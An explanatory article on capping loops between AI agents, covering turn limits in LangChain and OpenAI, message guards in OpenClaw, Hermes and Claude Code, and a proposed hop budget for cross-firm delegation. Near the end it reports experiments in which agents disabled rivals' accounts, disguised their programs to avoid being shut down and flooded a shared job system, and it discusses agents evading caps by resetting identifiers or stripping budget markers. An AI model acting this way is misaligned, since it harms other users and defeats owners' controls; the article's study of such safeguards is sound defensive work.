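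LangChain's Deep Agents Code doesn't accept a step limit below 25. According to LangChain's *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR*, a lower value would break runs that are otherwise valid, so the program ignores it and uses the next applicable setting or the default. As a result, even someone who deliberately chooses ten for a small task gets a higher limit.

A setting can also get lost when a program is deployed. In *Increasing recursion limit on deployment*, a post on LangChain's forum, rkauf reported that a limit of 100 worked locally, but the deployed program still stopped at 25. Stopping early is the safer error. If a developer had lowered the limit instead, the deployed program could run past it, so it is worth testing a cap by running a deliberate loop on the deployed program.

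The forum member who answered nirgi suggested two kinds of cap. The first limits model calls and tool calls to what the task needs, and ends the run in an orderly way. The second is LangGraph's step limit, set five to ten times higher than the worst expected case, to catch programming errors. The suggested settings were 15 model calls, 60 tool calls and 200 steps, so that an ordinary task that runs long reaches a call limit before the step limit.

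### What happens when an agent reaches its cap

By default, OpenAI's framework and LangGraph both stop with an error. This makes the problem hard to overlook, but the program may lose the work the agent has done. *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes an agent that seemed to have completed some of its work when it reached the cap. The developer couldn't retrieve the final output or the last tool result. Catching the error and allowing one more round of tool calls produced the same error again.

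An error also doesn't undo what the agent has already done, such as sending six of ten emails. A program that responds to the error by restarting the task may email the same people again, and it gives the agent another full allowance of turns each time. The turn cap is then inside a retry loop and no longer limits the total number of turns.

Saving the agent's progress and continuing from there is safer. LangGraph can store the program's state after each step. After an error, a developer can read the stored messages or resume the run with a higher limit, so in effect the cap only pauses the work.

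OpenAI's *Running agents*, an overview on the company's developer site, treats reaching the turn cap as a failure and waiting for a person's approval as an expected pause. After an approval, the program should resume the saved run instead of starting a new one, partly to keep the turn count consistent.

Developers who don't want users to see an error can supply a replacement answer. In OpenAI's example, an agent with a cap of three turns replies that it couldn't finish and asks the user to narrow the request. The developer can keep this reply out of the conversation history so that the model doesn't read it on the next run. The reply is accurate about the failure, but it contains none of the agent's partial results. It would also be a poor choice if the user were another agent, because that agent might send a narrower request and start a new run.

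The program can also make an agent that reaches its cap answer with what it has. *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in a procedure to find which part of a system of agents caused a failure. The agents first assess their own work, then question one another, and finally vote in private. Each agent may make at most eight model calls during the questioning, and the program asks any agent that reaches this limit to vote immediately. With twelve agents, the most tested, the questioning can therefore take at most 96 model calls.

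The forced vote gives every agent a say, and ending the questioning early probably did little harm while saving the cost of more calls. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that agents were more accurate when they voted after assessing their own work, without seeing the others' assessments or questioning one another. Sharing the assessments led agents to agree on a culprit, often the wrong one. Questioning then broke up this agreement but did not restore the lost accuracy.

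A forced answer suits a vote because a vote has a simple form and the procedure combines it with others. It is riskier when the answer directly triggers an action, such as a payment, because the model may present a guess as a finished result. Even in POIROT, an agent that names no faulty component may have found nothing wrong or may have run out of calls before finding the fault. A program that needs to distinguish these cases should itself record that the agent reached its cap, rather than rely on the model to report it.

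## Limits on messages between AI agents in OpenClaw, Hermes and Claude Code

A turn cap on one agent resets with every incoming message, so it can't end a conversation between two agents. By November 2026, the agent programs OpenClaw (which Ash and Flux ran on), Hermes (which also answers email) and Anthropic's Claude Code had separate limits for such conversations. Which loops a limit can stop depends mainly on what it counts. Some limits count the replies to one request, and others count messages per minute, per conversation or per session.

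### Replies between an owner's OpenClaw agents

OpenClaw divides an agent's work into sessions, each with its own transcript. An agent in one session can use a tool to write to another session, and an owner can allow this between different agents. As of June 2026, OpenClaw's *Session tools* describes an exchange with three stages:

1. The first agent sends a message.
2. The second agent answers.
3. The two agents take turns replying, for up to five more turns by default.

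One request therefore leads to at most seven messages. The owner can set the number of turns in the third stage from 0 to 20. Even at 20, the total is only 22, because each turn sends one message to one recipient.

The second agent can end the exchange early by replying with the code word REPLY_SKIP, which tells OpenClaw's software to start no further turn. If the agent never uses it, the cap ends the exchange. Ash had no such code word on Discord, where each announcement that it was "done responding" became another message.

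The cap applies to each request, so a later request from the first agent can start a new exchange. OpenClaw's documentation mentions no limit on the number of requests. Two other defaults make such exchanges less likely. An agent's session tools reach only its current session and the sessions it has started, so separate agents can't write to each other unless the owner widens this setting. Sub-agents, which an agent starts for background work, don't get these tools unless the owner allows another level of sub-agents.

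### Twenty messages a minute in a chat room

Agents can also exchange messages as bots in a chat room. OpenClaw accepts messages from other bots by default on platforms including Discord, Slack and Mattermost, subject to its usual rules about who may write to an agent and whether a message has to mention it. As of 24 November 2026, OpenClaw's *Bot loop protection* describes a rate guard for these rooms that counts the messages between two bots in both directions. If they exchange more than 20 within 60 seconds, OpenClaw ignores the pair for the next 60 seconds. Operators can change all three numbers.

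OpenClaw drops messages during the pause instead of delaying them, as Tournoij's email responder does. If two bots answer each other every second, the twenty-first message gets no answer, and the loop ends. However, a dropped message can stay visible to the agent as part of the conversation, so a person's question or a scheduled job could lead the agent to read and answer it later.

The guard can't stop a slower loop. Two agents that each take five seconds to write a reply exchange 12 messages a minute and never reach the limit. At exactly 20 a minute, they could exchange 28,800 messages a day without a pause. If each message cost 20 cents, as it did at Evan Ratliff's company, that would come to $5,760 a day. When Ratliff's agents joked about a company offsite, they sent a little over one message a minute, far too few to trigger the guard.

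In July 2026, OpenClaw's *Bot loop protection* stated that the guard "prevents two bot identities from replying to each other indefinitely". By November, the page described a limit on rapid exchanges and warned that slower ones can continue. The new wording corrected the claim but did not change the default limits.

The total budget also grows with the number of bots, because each pair has its own. If five bots in one room post equally often and read each other's posts, each can post ten times a minute, for a total of 50 messages, before any pair exceeds 20. On Discord, each channel has a separate budget, so a pair that is active in several channels can exchange more messages. On Telegram, one budget covers all the topics in a chat.

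### Bot labels that the platform sets

OpenClaw has to identify both participants as bots before it can apply the guard. Discord, Slack, Google Chat, Feishu and Telegram supply this information with the message, and a Mattermost server marks posts from bots. These labels are automation markers like email's Auto-Submitted header, but the platform adds them instead of the sender, so neither the agent's developer nor the model can leave them out.

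Moore's email rules use the label to prevent replies, which would not work for agents that are supposed to cooperate. OpenClaw lets bots answer each other and uses the label to decide which messages count toward a limit.

But the label describes the account, so a program that posts through a person's account would look like a person, just as a GitHub workflow does when it uses a personal token. On Matrix, another chat system, OpenClaw depends on the operator to list the bot accounts, so it doesn't count a bot that is missing from the list. On platforms that don't reliably identify bots, OpenClaw relies on its ordinary filters instead of the guard.

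The guard has another gap on Telegram, where a bot can post in the name of a channel and might not be identified as the author. OpenClaw doesn't count these posts or those of anonymous group administrators, so two bots that post only as a channel can answer each other at any speed without triggering the guard. They still have to pass OpenClaw's checks on who may write to an agent, which an owner can use to block them.

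### A shared budget for group discussions

OpenClaw has a stricter limit for discussions in which several of its agents respond to the same incoming message. Such a discussion can last at most four rounds and 32 turns across all agents, where a turn is one run of one agent. Five agents would reach the round limit after 20 turns, while ten would reach the turn limit early in the fourth round. The discussion also ends if every agent passes.

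OpenClaw reserves a turn for each agent before starting several at once, so two agents can't both take the last turn. The budget limits turns rather than messages, and an agent can send several messages in one turn.

OpenClaw keeps this budget only in memory, so the count is lost when its server program restarts. This is harmless if the restart also ends the discussion for good. But the agents' earlier posts may still be in the room, and if one of those posts starts a new discussion, the agents get another four rounds and 32 turns, because each incoming message gets its own budget.

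### Hermes and the conversation identifier

Hermes agents can exchange tasks with agents on other machines, including those running different software, through an open standard called Agent2Agent (A2A). As of 1 November 2026, Nous Research's *A2A (Agent-to-Agent)* lists a default limit of five turns per conversation, which an owner can raise to 20.

Hermes gives each conversation an identifier and applies the cap to each identifier separately, so a new identifier starts a new count. For example, if two agents discussing a report under the identifier "report-1" reach the cap after five turns, the calling agent can send its next question under "report-2" and the two can continue for another five turns.

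A calling agent can bypass the cap unintentionally. When a Hermes agent calls another agent, the conversation identifier is optional, so the calling agent's model can reuse the old one or start a new conversation. A follow-up question may look like a new task, which makes a new identifier a sensible choice. Ordinary code enforces the cap, but the calling model's output can determine which conversation's count a message is added to. Nous Research's claim that the caps "stop two agents ping-ponging forever" is therefore true only within one conversation.

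Hermes has another limit that a new identifier doesn't reset. It accepts at most 60 requests a minute from each identity, and an owner can give every outside agent its own access token so that Hermes can tell them apart. This limit prevents an overload, but it doesn't prevent a long conversation because it still allows 86,400 requests a day. A daily limit per agent, based on the same tokens, would prevent both.

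Some reply loops are less likely with A2A calls because Hermes returns its answer as the result of the caller's task, rather than as a new message that wakes the caller. The loop continues only if the caller's model makes another call. The tools for calling other agents are also off by default, and an owner has to enable them separately for tasks that come from outside.

If several owners do enable them, agent A can call B, B can call C, and C can call A. Each call may have its own identifier, in which case the task keeps circulating although no conversation gets past its first turn. Hermes also has a tool that sends one task to every known agent with a certain skill. The fan-out can then be greater than one, and a cap on turns per conversation doesn't limit it.

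### Does a loop between Claude Code sessions stop on its own?

Anthropic (2026) added messaging between a user's Claude Code sessions in the week of 3 August. For example, a session that changes a database can warn another session that depends on that database. Claude may send these messages without the user asking, and a message to an idle session starts a new turn there. Two sessions can therefore keep starting new turns in each other.

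In its documentation of November 2026, Anthropic lists three safeguards in the receiving session:

- It limits how fast it accepts repeated messages from one sender.
- It drops a message that is identical to another one that arrived shortly before.
- It keeps at most 50 accepted messages waiting for Claude to read.

The three safeguards don't guarantee that every loop between two sessions will end, although Anthropic concludes that such a loop "therefore stops on its own". Suppose each session waits for the other's message, spends a minute on it and then writes a new answer. The queue never contains more than one message, and no two messages are identical. Each session sends one message every two minutes. Anthropic doesn't publish the rate it allows, but if it is higher than that, the loop passes all three safeguards.

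The safeguards work better against other loops. The rate limit stops two sessions that answer each other within seconds, and the duplicate check stops a session that keeps repeating one sentence. When many sessions write to a busy one, the queue prevents the backlog from growing without limit. It doesn't end the traffic, because Claude makes room for new messages as it reads the old ones.

When a session drops a message, the sender may get a notice. As of September 2026, according to Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions*, a notice to an interactive session on the same machine identifies the limit that applied and instructs Claude not to resend right away. Without this notice, the sender might assume the message was lost and resend it, adding to the traffic. But the notice also suggests putting anything that still matters in one later message, which can restart the exchange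 after the limit has cut it off.

Anthropic's list of error messages better supports the claim that loops stop. As of late November 2026, it includes a fourth reason for dropping a message, which is that the message continued a long chain of replies. Its example is a chain that includes a session on another machine. To continue, the user has to type an instruction into one of the sessions, and the message Claude then sends begins a new chain.

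Claude Code must therefore have some way to recognise that a reply belongs to an earlier chain, which the hop limit in an internet packet can't do. This kind of limit can stop a slow loop whose wording changes every time. However, Anthropic doesn't give the maximum chain length, and it says these chains "can be cut off", so some loops may not be stopped.

The Claude desktop app has a simpler limit on how many messages a session in its Code tab can send to the user's other sessions before the user types again. Anthropic raised this limit from 10 to 20 on 9 November (Anthropic, 2026). Two sessions can therefore exchange at most 40 messages while the user is away, and five can send at most 100. Like Ratliff's rule of one or two messages per agent, this restricts the total volume, but software counts the messages.

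Under Claude Code's default settings, two sessions can't start an unattended loop if one asks for permission to act and the user has let the other act without asking. Claude Code holds messages in both directions until the user approves them, and normally drops them after five minutes without an answer. If both sessions ask for permission, or neither does, they can message each other freely.

### What the software enforces and what the model decides

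All three programs combine rules that ordinary code carries out with instructions that a model may disregard.

| Safeguard | What the software does | What depends on the model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's reply cap | Ends the exchange after the last permitted turn | Whether to end it earlier with the code word |
| OpenClaw's label for messages from other sessions | Adds the label to the message and the transcript | Whether to treat the message as information or as a user's instruction |
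| Hermes's turn cap | Counts the turns under each identifier | Whether the calling agent reuses the identifier |
| Hermes's treatment of outside text | Filters the text, marks it as untrusted and blocks operator commands | Whether to do what the text asks |
| Claude Code's notice about a dropped message | Drops the message and reports it | Whether to wait before sending more |
| Claude Code's treatment of incoming messages | Refuses to count them as the user's approval or run commands in them | Whether to change settings because another session asked |

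In OpenClaw and Claude Code, the program that delivers a message adds the label, so the model that wrote the message can't present itself as the user. OpenClaw began recording the origin of these messages in transcripts on 13 February 2026, five days after the relay between Ash and Flux began, according to its source history (OpenClaw, 2026).

These labels are mainly meant to keep one agent from giving another orders, and they don't require the receiver to stay silent. If Ash sent Flux a labelled message asking for its opinion, Flux could correctly treat the message as coming from another agent and still answer it. Ash could then reply to that answer in the same way. To stop such an exchange, the software would have to count the labelled messages, as OpenClaw does with messages from bots in chat rooms.

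Claude Code also relies on one label from the sender's side, the sending session's report of its own permissions, when it decides whether to hold a message. If a message has no such report, Claude Code holds it when the receiving session acts without asking for permission, and delivers it when the receiving session does ask. In the second case, the receiving session's permission prompts are the remaining protection.

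### The relay under each limit

The relay between Ash and Flux is a useful test of message limits because each message triggered exactly one more and the wording kept changing. At 200 tokens a message, the token total first reported comes to about 300 messages. That is about 33 a day over the nine days first reported, or five a minute if the agents sent them all in one hour, the corrected duration.

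The table shows what each limit would do at these two speeds if the messages passed through the part of the program that limit covers and nobody intervened.

| Limit | 33 messages a day | Five messages a minute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's reply cap | Stops the relay after 7 messages, or about 4½ hours | Stops it in just over a minute |
| OpenClaw's chat guard | No effect | No effect |
| OpenClaw's group budget | Stops it after 8 turns, or about 5 hours | Stops it in about a minute and a half |
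| Hermes's turn cap | Stops it after 5 turns, unless the identifier changes | The same |
| Claude Code's duplicate check and queue | No effect | No effect |
| Claude Code's rate limit | Very probably no effect | Depends on the unpublished rate |
| The desktop app's message budget | Stops it after 40 messages, or a little over a day | Stops it in 8 minutes |

The relay would not have triggered the chat guard at either speed, five messages a minute or 33 a day, because the guard lets two bots exchange 20 a minute, or 28,800 a day. The guard was the only OpenClaw limit designed for two bots answering each other's posts on Discord, where the relay took place.

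OpenClaw already had the reply cap, which would have stopped the relay within seven messages if it had applied. According to the source history, the cap and its code word date from 4 January 2026, more than a month before the relay. At that time five turns was also the highest setting, so an owner could only lower it. The cap had no effect because Ash and Flux wrote to each other on Discord, as the researcher had asked, instead of through OpenClaw's session tools. Those tools probably couldn't have connected them anyway, because each agent had its own machine.

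Agents could also switch routes in the middle of a conversation. If an agent reaches the cap on replies between sessions but also has access to a chat room or an email account, it could continue the conversation there, where the earlier messages don't count. To prevent this, an owner would have to limit the total number of messages between each pair of agents across every route they can use.

An operator could try to stop the slow relay by lowering the chat guard's limit from 20 messages a minute to 20 a day. The guard would then have dropped the twenty-first message after about 14½ hours, but it would also have interrupted any two bots with more than 20 useful messages to exchange in a day. The relay might still have continued, because the agents ran it with cron jobs. The guard checks incoming messages, whereas a cron job starts an agent at a set time. After the one-minute pause, that agent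 could have found the dropped message in the channel and answered it.

The desktop app's budget would have needed no such adjustment, but it stops the relay only if the user stays away. At 33 messages a day, each of the two agents sends 16 or 17. If a person types something into both sessions once a day, even about an unrelated task, neither agent reaches the limit of 20 and the relay continues. Under the earlier budget of 10, each agent would have run out after about 14 hours and waited for the person to return.

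## Carrying a hop budget between agents of different owners

OpenClaw, Hermes and Claude Code can each count only the messages that pass through them. When several companies' agents hand work to one another, no single program has access to the whole chain, so the messages have to carry the count. The companies need a place in the message for the count, a rule for lowering it, and a reason to follow the rule.

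### What A2A 1.0 leaves out

Agent2Agent (A2A), the open standard through which Hermes agents exchange tasks, is an obvious place to carry a hop budget. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, reports that more than 150 organisations support the standard and that version 1.0 dates from March 2026. A2A treats each agent as opaque, so a caller sees the skills another agent advertises and the progress of the task, but not that agent's tools, memory or plans. Agent A may therefore never find out that agent B has passed its task on to agent C.

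The A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* contains no hop count, no limit on the depth of delegation and no rule against loops. Its identifiers don't link the requests in a chain either. The agent that receives a request creates the task identifier, so when A asks B and B asks C, C creates a new one. A message can list related tasks, but this is optional.

A2A has no automation marker. Every message has a role, "user" or "agent", but "user" only means that the caller sent the message to the agent it called. Ghumare's sample program sends its messages as "user", whether they come from a person or another agent.

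The specification recommends rate limits on all operations but doesn't suggest a number. It also lets agents use message identifiers to detect duplicates, but this doesn't stop reply loops.

### Permissions that shrink but don't run out

Several proposals for agents have reached the IETF, the internet's main standards body, as Internet-Drafts, which are working documents that expire after six months, not standards. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), itself a draft, mentions several dozen others on agents' identity or delegation. It also reports that the IETF's OAuth group formally took on work on agents that act for users in June 2026. OAuth is a standard for giving a program a token, a credential with limited permissions, to act on someone's behalf.

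Most of these proposals concern what an agent may do rather than how many times a task may be passed on. Reddy, Sarker and Yao (2026), in *Agentic AI Use Cases and Requirements*, expect any agent in a chain to delegate further. They require that no agent pass on more authority than it received, and that every agent can identify who first authorised the task. Their requirements for such chains set no maximum depth. *Agent Delegation Chain* (Asor, 2026) likewise requires each hop's authority to be a subset of the previous hop's.

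However, an agent can pass on all the authority it received, because a subset can be the whole set. If A lets B read a calendar, B can give C the same permission, C can give it back to A, and the loop can continue forever without breaking the rule. If P(n) is the authority at hop *n*, the rule requires only that P(n + 1) ⊆ P(n), whereas a hop count must fall by one at each hop, so h(n + 1) = h(n) − 1.

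*An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) adds a time limit. Each link in a chain of permissions must expire no later than the link before it, so the first link's expiry limits the whole chain. The original time to live was similarly meant to limit a packet's age in seconds. The time limit doesn't restrict fan-out, and it allows faster agents more hops. With an expiry of one hour, agents that take a minute per hop can make 60 hops, and agents that take two seconds can make 1,800.

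Sarker, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Interoperable Protocol Framework (AIPF)*, ask for hop limits only in the systems that help agents find one another across organisations. For delegated work, they require each recipient to check that nobody has forged or expanded the authority. Other drafts come closer to a hop budget for the work itself. One includes a "write budget" with a count and an identifier for the chain, and another discusses limits on delegation depth.

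Park and Siddique (2026), in *Architectural Requirements for Supporting AI Agents on the Internet*, deal most directly with the risk that a small request to an agent can set off expensive computation, messages or payments. They recommend quotas, spending limits, rate controls and limited task lifetimes. They also want each delegation to state whether the recipient may delegate again. This in effect sets a hop limit of zero when further delegation is forbidden, and no limit otherwise.

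Park and Siddique's warning about lost connections also matters for loops. An A2A caller waits by default until the task finishes or pauses. If A calls B, B calls C and C calls A, every lap leaves three more calls open. A timeout may close a connection, but they point out that the task at the other end can continue without it. If the caller then repeats its request, two loops may be running instead of one.

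### An illustrative hop budget

The following design is an illustration, not an existing standard or a proposal from any of these drafts. Each message between agents has five fields.

| Field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Root task identifier | Connects the message to the request that started the work |
| Hops left | Limits how many further messages the task may cause |
| Money left | Limits what agents may still charge to whoever started the task |
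| Automation marker | Shows that a program sent the message |
| Signed path record | Lists the firms that have handled the task and the hops each one passed on |

The agents follow four rules:

1. Each message uses up one hop, and a reply continues the count of the message it answers.
2. An agent that sends several messages at once divides the remaining hops among them.
3. A message that arrives without a budget gets a low default of two hops.
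4. When no hops are left, an agent may only send a final notice back along the path, and nobody may answer it.

Suppose an agent receives a message with *h* hops left and sends *k* messages with h₁, h₂, …, h_k hops left. The first two rules require

(h₁ + 1) + (h₂ + 1) + … + (h_k + 1) ≤ h.

Each message and all the messages it triggers must therefore fit within its sender's share. A budget of eight allows at most eight messages in total, apart from final notices, whatever the fan-out. With an ordinary hop limit of eight, every branch inherits the full remaining count, so the total could reach 510 if each agent sent two messages every time.

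### Three firms and a budget of eight

Suppose firm A organises events, B is a caterer and C delivers B's food. Someone at A asks the firm's agent to order lunch for a conference and gives it a budget of eight hops, plus $20 for the other agents' fees. B's agent charges $2 for each answer to A, and C's charges $1 for each answer to B.

| Message | Hops left | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A asks B for a quote | 7 | $20 |
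| 2. B asks C for a delivery price | 6 | $20 |
| 3. C gives B the price | 5 | $19 |
| 4. B gives A the quote | 4 | $17 |
| 5. A places the order | 3 | $17 |
| 6. B books the delivery | 2 | $17 |
| 7. C confirms to B | 1 | $16 |
| 8. B confirms to A | 0 | $14 |

The budget is just large enough. If A and B had started thanking each other after the quote, they could have exchanged four more messages before the hops ran out.

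A single useful question can also exhaust the budget. Suppose C has to ask B for the delivery time before it can give a price. The question and its answer use two hops, so B's booking becomes the eighth message. C receives it with no hops left and can't send an ordinary confirmation. Without the fourth rule, C would deliver lunch to a customer who didn't know whether anyone had accepted the order. With the rule, C can report the booking in a final notice, which can't start another exchange because nobody may answer it.

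If A instead asks B and C for separate quotes at the same time, the two messages use two hops and each firm gets three of the remaining six. If both answer immediately, each answer comes back with two hops left, giving A four more to use. Returning unused hops is safe here because used hops are never restored, but A must count the hops from each answer only once, even if the answer arrives twice.

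### Parts that already exist

W3C Trace Context, a web standard for following a request through several services, could supply the root task identifier. Its header carries an identifier that services normally pass on when they call one another. But the standard also lets a service at the edge of a protected network start a new trace, which would break the link to the root task.

OAuth token exchange could help with the path record. A program can exchange the token it received for one that works at the next service, and the new token can list the programs that acted earlier. However, the standard does not let services use the earlier names to decide on access. HTTP Message Signatures, another web standard, let a sender sign chosen parts of a request, which could include the hop budget. Park and Siddique list both standards among the foundations that agents could build on.

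The two counts could travel in an A2A extension, an optional addition to the protocol. According to *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), an article from the agent identity project AGNTCY, extension data travels in a message's metadata, and agents should treat it as untrusted when it comes from an outside party. An agent that receives a message with a hop budget of a million should therefore apply its own maximum.

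An A2A agent can also mark an extension as required and refuse callers that don't support it. C could then require hop budgets without waiting for a new version of A2A, but it would lose any customers whose agents couldn't comply.

Some drafts already contain a signed path record. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a verifiable list of delegations inside a token. *HDP Agentic Delegation* (Dalugoda, 2026) proposes a separate token to which each agent adds a signed entry. Its October version specifies that this token confers no authority and is not used in access decisions. Auditors read it afterwards, so it could help them find a loop but would not stop one.

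### How the budget gets lost

An agent often rewrites a message before passing it on. In Ghumare's example of an A2A server, the program around the agent extracts the text of an incoming message and gives the agent only that. If the agent requests help from another firm, its model writes a new request based on the text. The model doesn't receive the metadata, so the surrounding program has to copy the budget into the new request. Putting the budget in the text would be less reliable, because a model summarising the text could omit or change the number.

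New tasks cause a similar problem. A finished A2A task accepts no further messages, so even a follow-up question starts another task, and the agent may also start a new conversation. The program must then decide whether the new task continues the old work. A weekly stationery order should get a new budget each week, but a third attempt at the same order should not.

The budget can also be lost when an agent switches channels. If B receives a request through A2A and contacts C by email, the email has no standard field for the number of hops left. B may then treat C's reply as the start of an unrelated conversation.

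Software that has never adopted the rule will usually drop the budget without an error. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* recommends ignoring unrecognised fields, as well as unsupported extensions unless an agent has made them compulsory. This lets old and new programs work together. An article from the Agentic AI Foundation, which now oversees A2A, describes an agent that attaches a structured record of its data sources to each answer. If the record is malformed or in a newer format, the receiving program silently drops it and still displays the answer. This is reasonable for a record of sources, but dropping a damaged budget would remove the limit, so the receiving program should apply the low default instead.

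As with AWS's count, losing the budget does more harm than forgetting to subtract from it. If A, B and C pass a task round in a circle and C deletes the budget, A treats the task as new on every lap and gives it the default two hops, so the loop never ends.

The default therefore needs to be combined with a limit that counts earlier messages, such as accepting at most 20 messages without a budget from any one firm each day. To apply this limit, an agent must require callers to identify themselves. An example policy from Microsoft for A2A agents similarly accepts at most 30 requests a minute from each agent and requires every request to include metadata about trust. Like Hermes's cap of 60 requests a minute, it would also need a daily limit to stop a slow loop.

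### What signatures prove

Firms could sign the path record as networks sign routes in BGPsec, with each signature also covering the root task identifier and the number of hops passed on. If A gives B seven hops and B claims to have received 70, C can see the number A signed and refuse the task.

B can, however, discard the whole record and start a new task in its own name. C would then receive a valid record that begins with B, and couldn't distinguish it from an ordinary new task, because firms start those all the time.

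Signatures also don't show whether B divided its hops correctly. If B has seven hops and contacts both C and D, it should subtract two for the messages and split the remaining five between them. If it instead gave each of them six, C and D would each see a valid chain in which the count fell from seven to six, and only someone who saw both messages would notice the mistake. If every firm did this, the budget would still limit the length of each chain, but no longer the total number of messages.

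A could prevent this by keeping the count on its own server and issuing a single-use permit for each message. But work would then stop whenever the server was unavailable, and A would learn about every supplier that B used. Even without permits, a path record reveals some business relationships, since C can see who B's customer is. Park and Siddique recommend audit identifiers that make it harder to track someone from one service to another, whereas a single root identifier for the whole chain makes it easier.

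A valid signature also doesn't show that the work is worth continuing. Park and Siddique warn that a compromised agent can produce valid requests and tamper-evident logs, and forbid treating a valid signature as proof of what the agent's principal currently wants. Ash and Flux, the agents in the relay experiment, could have signed every message correctly and continued just as long.

### Loops through a shared server

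A hop budget in a message can't limit agents that affect each other without exchanging messages. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of the same model each had to rewrite one server program in a different programming language. They had up to four hours, and at first none of them knew about the others.

The agents quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly found and stopped rival programs. Some disguised their own programs as another agent's. Each agent was reacting to changes on the server, much as the photograph function on AWS reacts to new files in its bucket.

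A hop budget would have done little here even if every agent had followed it. The three agents had separate instructions, so each would have had its own root task identifier and budget. The scripts could also have kept running after the agents that wrote them ran out of hops.

The server's owner is in a better position to stop such a loop, because all the changes go through the server. The server could record which task made each change and count how often one task undid another's work. After three reversals, for example, it could block further changes and ask a person to decide. The count would have to be stored where the agents couldn't alter it, since at least one agent in the experiment had full control of the shared machine.

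Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of the runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent shutting the others out or never settled. In many of the successful runs, agents left apologies in shared files, removed their hostile code and asked for a human to intervene.

In 2025, Cemri and colleagues listed failing to recognise stopping conditions among the common faults of multi-agent programs. Anthropic's results suggest that newer models are better at stopping, at least in this kind of conflict. But the most capable models often locked the others out before negotiating, so an owner can't rely on the agents to stop before they do damage.

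In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents shared a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that tried to submit jobs 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. A hop limit would not have helped, because each request was a new message on its first hop. The system's owner would have needed to set a quota for each agent.

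### Who gains from removing a marker

Router owners have no reason to leave a packet's hop limit unchanged, but an agent's owner may benefit from a missing budget. Suppose B has no hops left and one more question to C would complete a sale. C will refuse to answer if B reports the true count, but will treat the question as new if the budget is missing. B then gets the sale, while C does the extra work. B's programmers may leave out the budget without intending any harm, just as GitHub users who switch to a personal token often only want their tests to run.

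An agent might also remove a marker without any instruction from its owner. The agents that disguised their programs in Anthropic's experiment did so because others shut the programs down when they recognized them. That experiment had no hop limits or automation markers, so it doesn't show how often agents would tamper with them. The disguises are still a good reason to have separate software, which the model can't access, add the budget after the model writes its message.

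The receiver can change the incentive by giving better treatment to messages that carry a valid budget. C might accept up to 20 hops for a message with a budget from a known firm. Without a budget, it might accept only two hops per message and 20 messages a day from each firm. B could still gain two hops by dropping a spent budget, but it would soon use up its daily allowance. C has to be willing to turn away some business, and at first most of its customers' agents would probably have no budget.

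### Whether spending limits are enough

Instead of using hop budgets, owners could limit what their own agents spend. If an owner pays for every model call, a spending limit can stop a loop through A2A, email, chat or shared files, as long as the loop keeps calling the model. The limit works even if no other firm cooperates, and it reveals nothing about customers or suppliers.

Owners can also use local caps on calls, such as LangChain's. In a thread on LangChain's forum, *Loop prevention in Deep Agents with repeated tool calls*, one commenter prefers these caps to a rule that stops an agent the first time it repeats a call. Such a rule would also stop agents that repeat a call for a good reason, such as to check whether a slow job has finished or a file was saved correctly.

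Strict hop limits can cut off useful work too. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 software projects for security flaws and coordinate through a shared forum. They found 266 flaws over a long run. The rate was roughly constant, so stopping halfway would have lost about half of them. A budget of eight messages would not have let each agent post even once. The agents also chose where to search as they went, so nobody could have known in advance how many messages they would need.

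Those agents all worked for one owner, who could see the results and decide whether to continue. Between firms, spending limits don't fully solve the problem. Suppose A and B each let their agents spend $50 a day, and each message costs its sender 20 cents. A loop between them can run to 500 messages in a day, costing $100, and resume the next morning if an unanswered message is still waiting. Until then, B's agent has no money left to answer other customers. The spending totals also don't show whether the money went to one useless conversation or many useful ones. A shared budget of eight hops would end the loop after $1.60 and identify the task that caused it.

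Using both is therefore best. The spending limit still works when another firm loses or removes the hop budget, and the hop budget usually stops a loop long before it reaches the spending limit.

A hop limit disrupts long tasks less if an agent that runs out of hops pauses instead of giving up. A2A already lets an agent pause a task and ask its caller for authorisation, and a caller that is working for someone else can pass the request further back. An agent with no hops left could use this to ask firm A for more. Reddy and colleagues also require a timeout for such requests, after which the agent halts the affected part of the task. Either a person at A or a program with its own fixed maximum should approve the extra hops. If an agent could approve them without limit, a loop could continue indefinitely.
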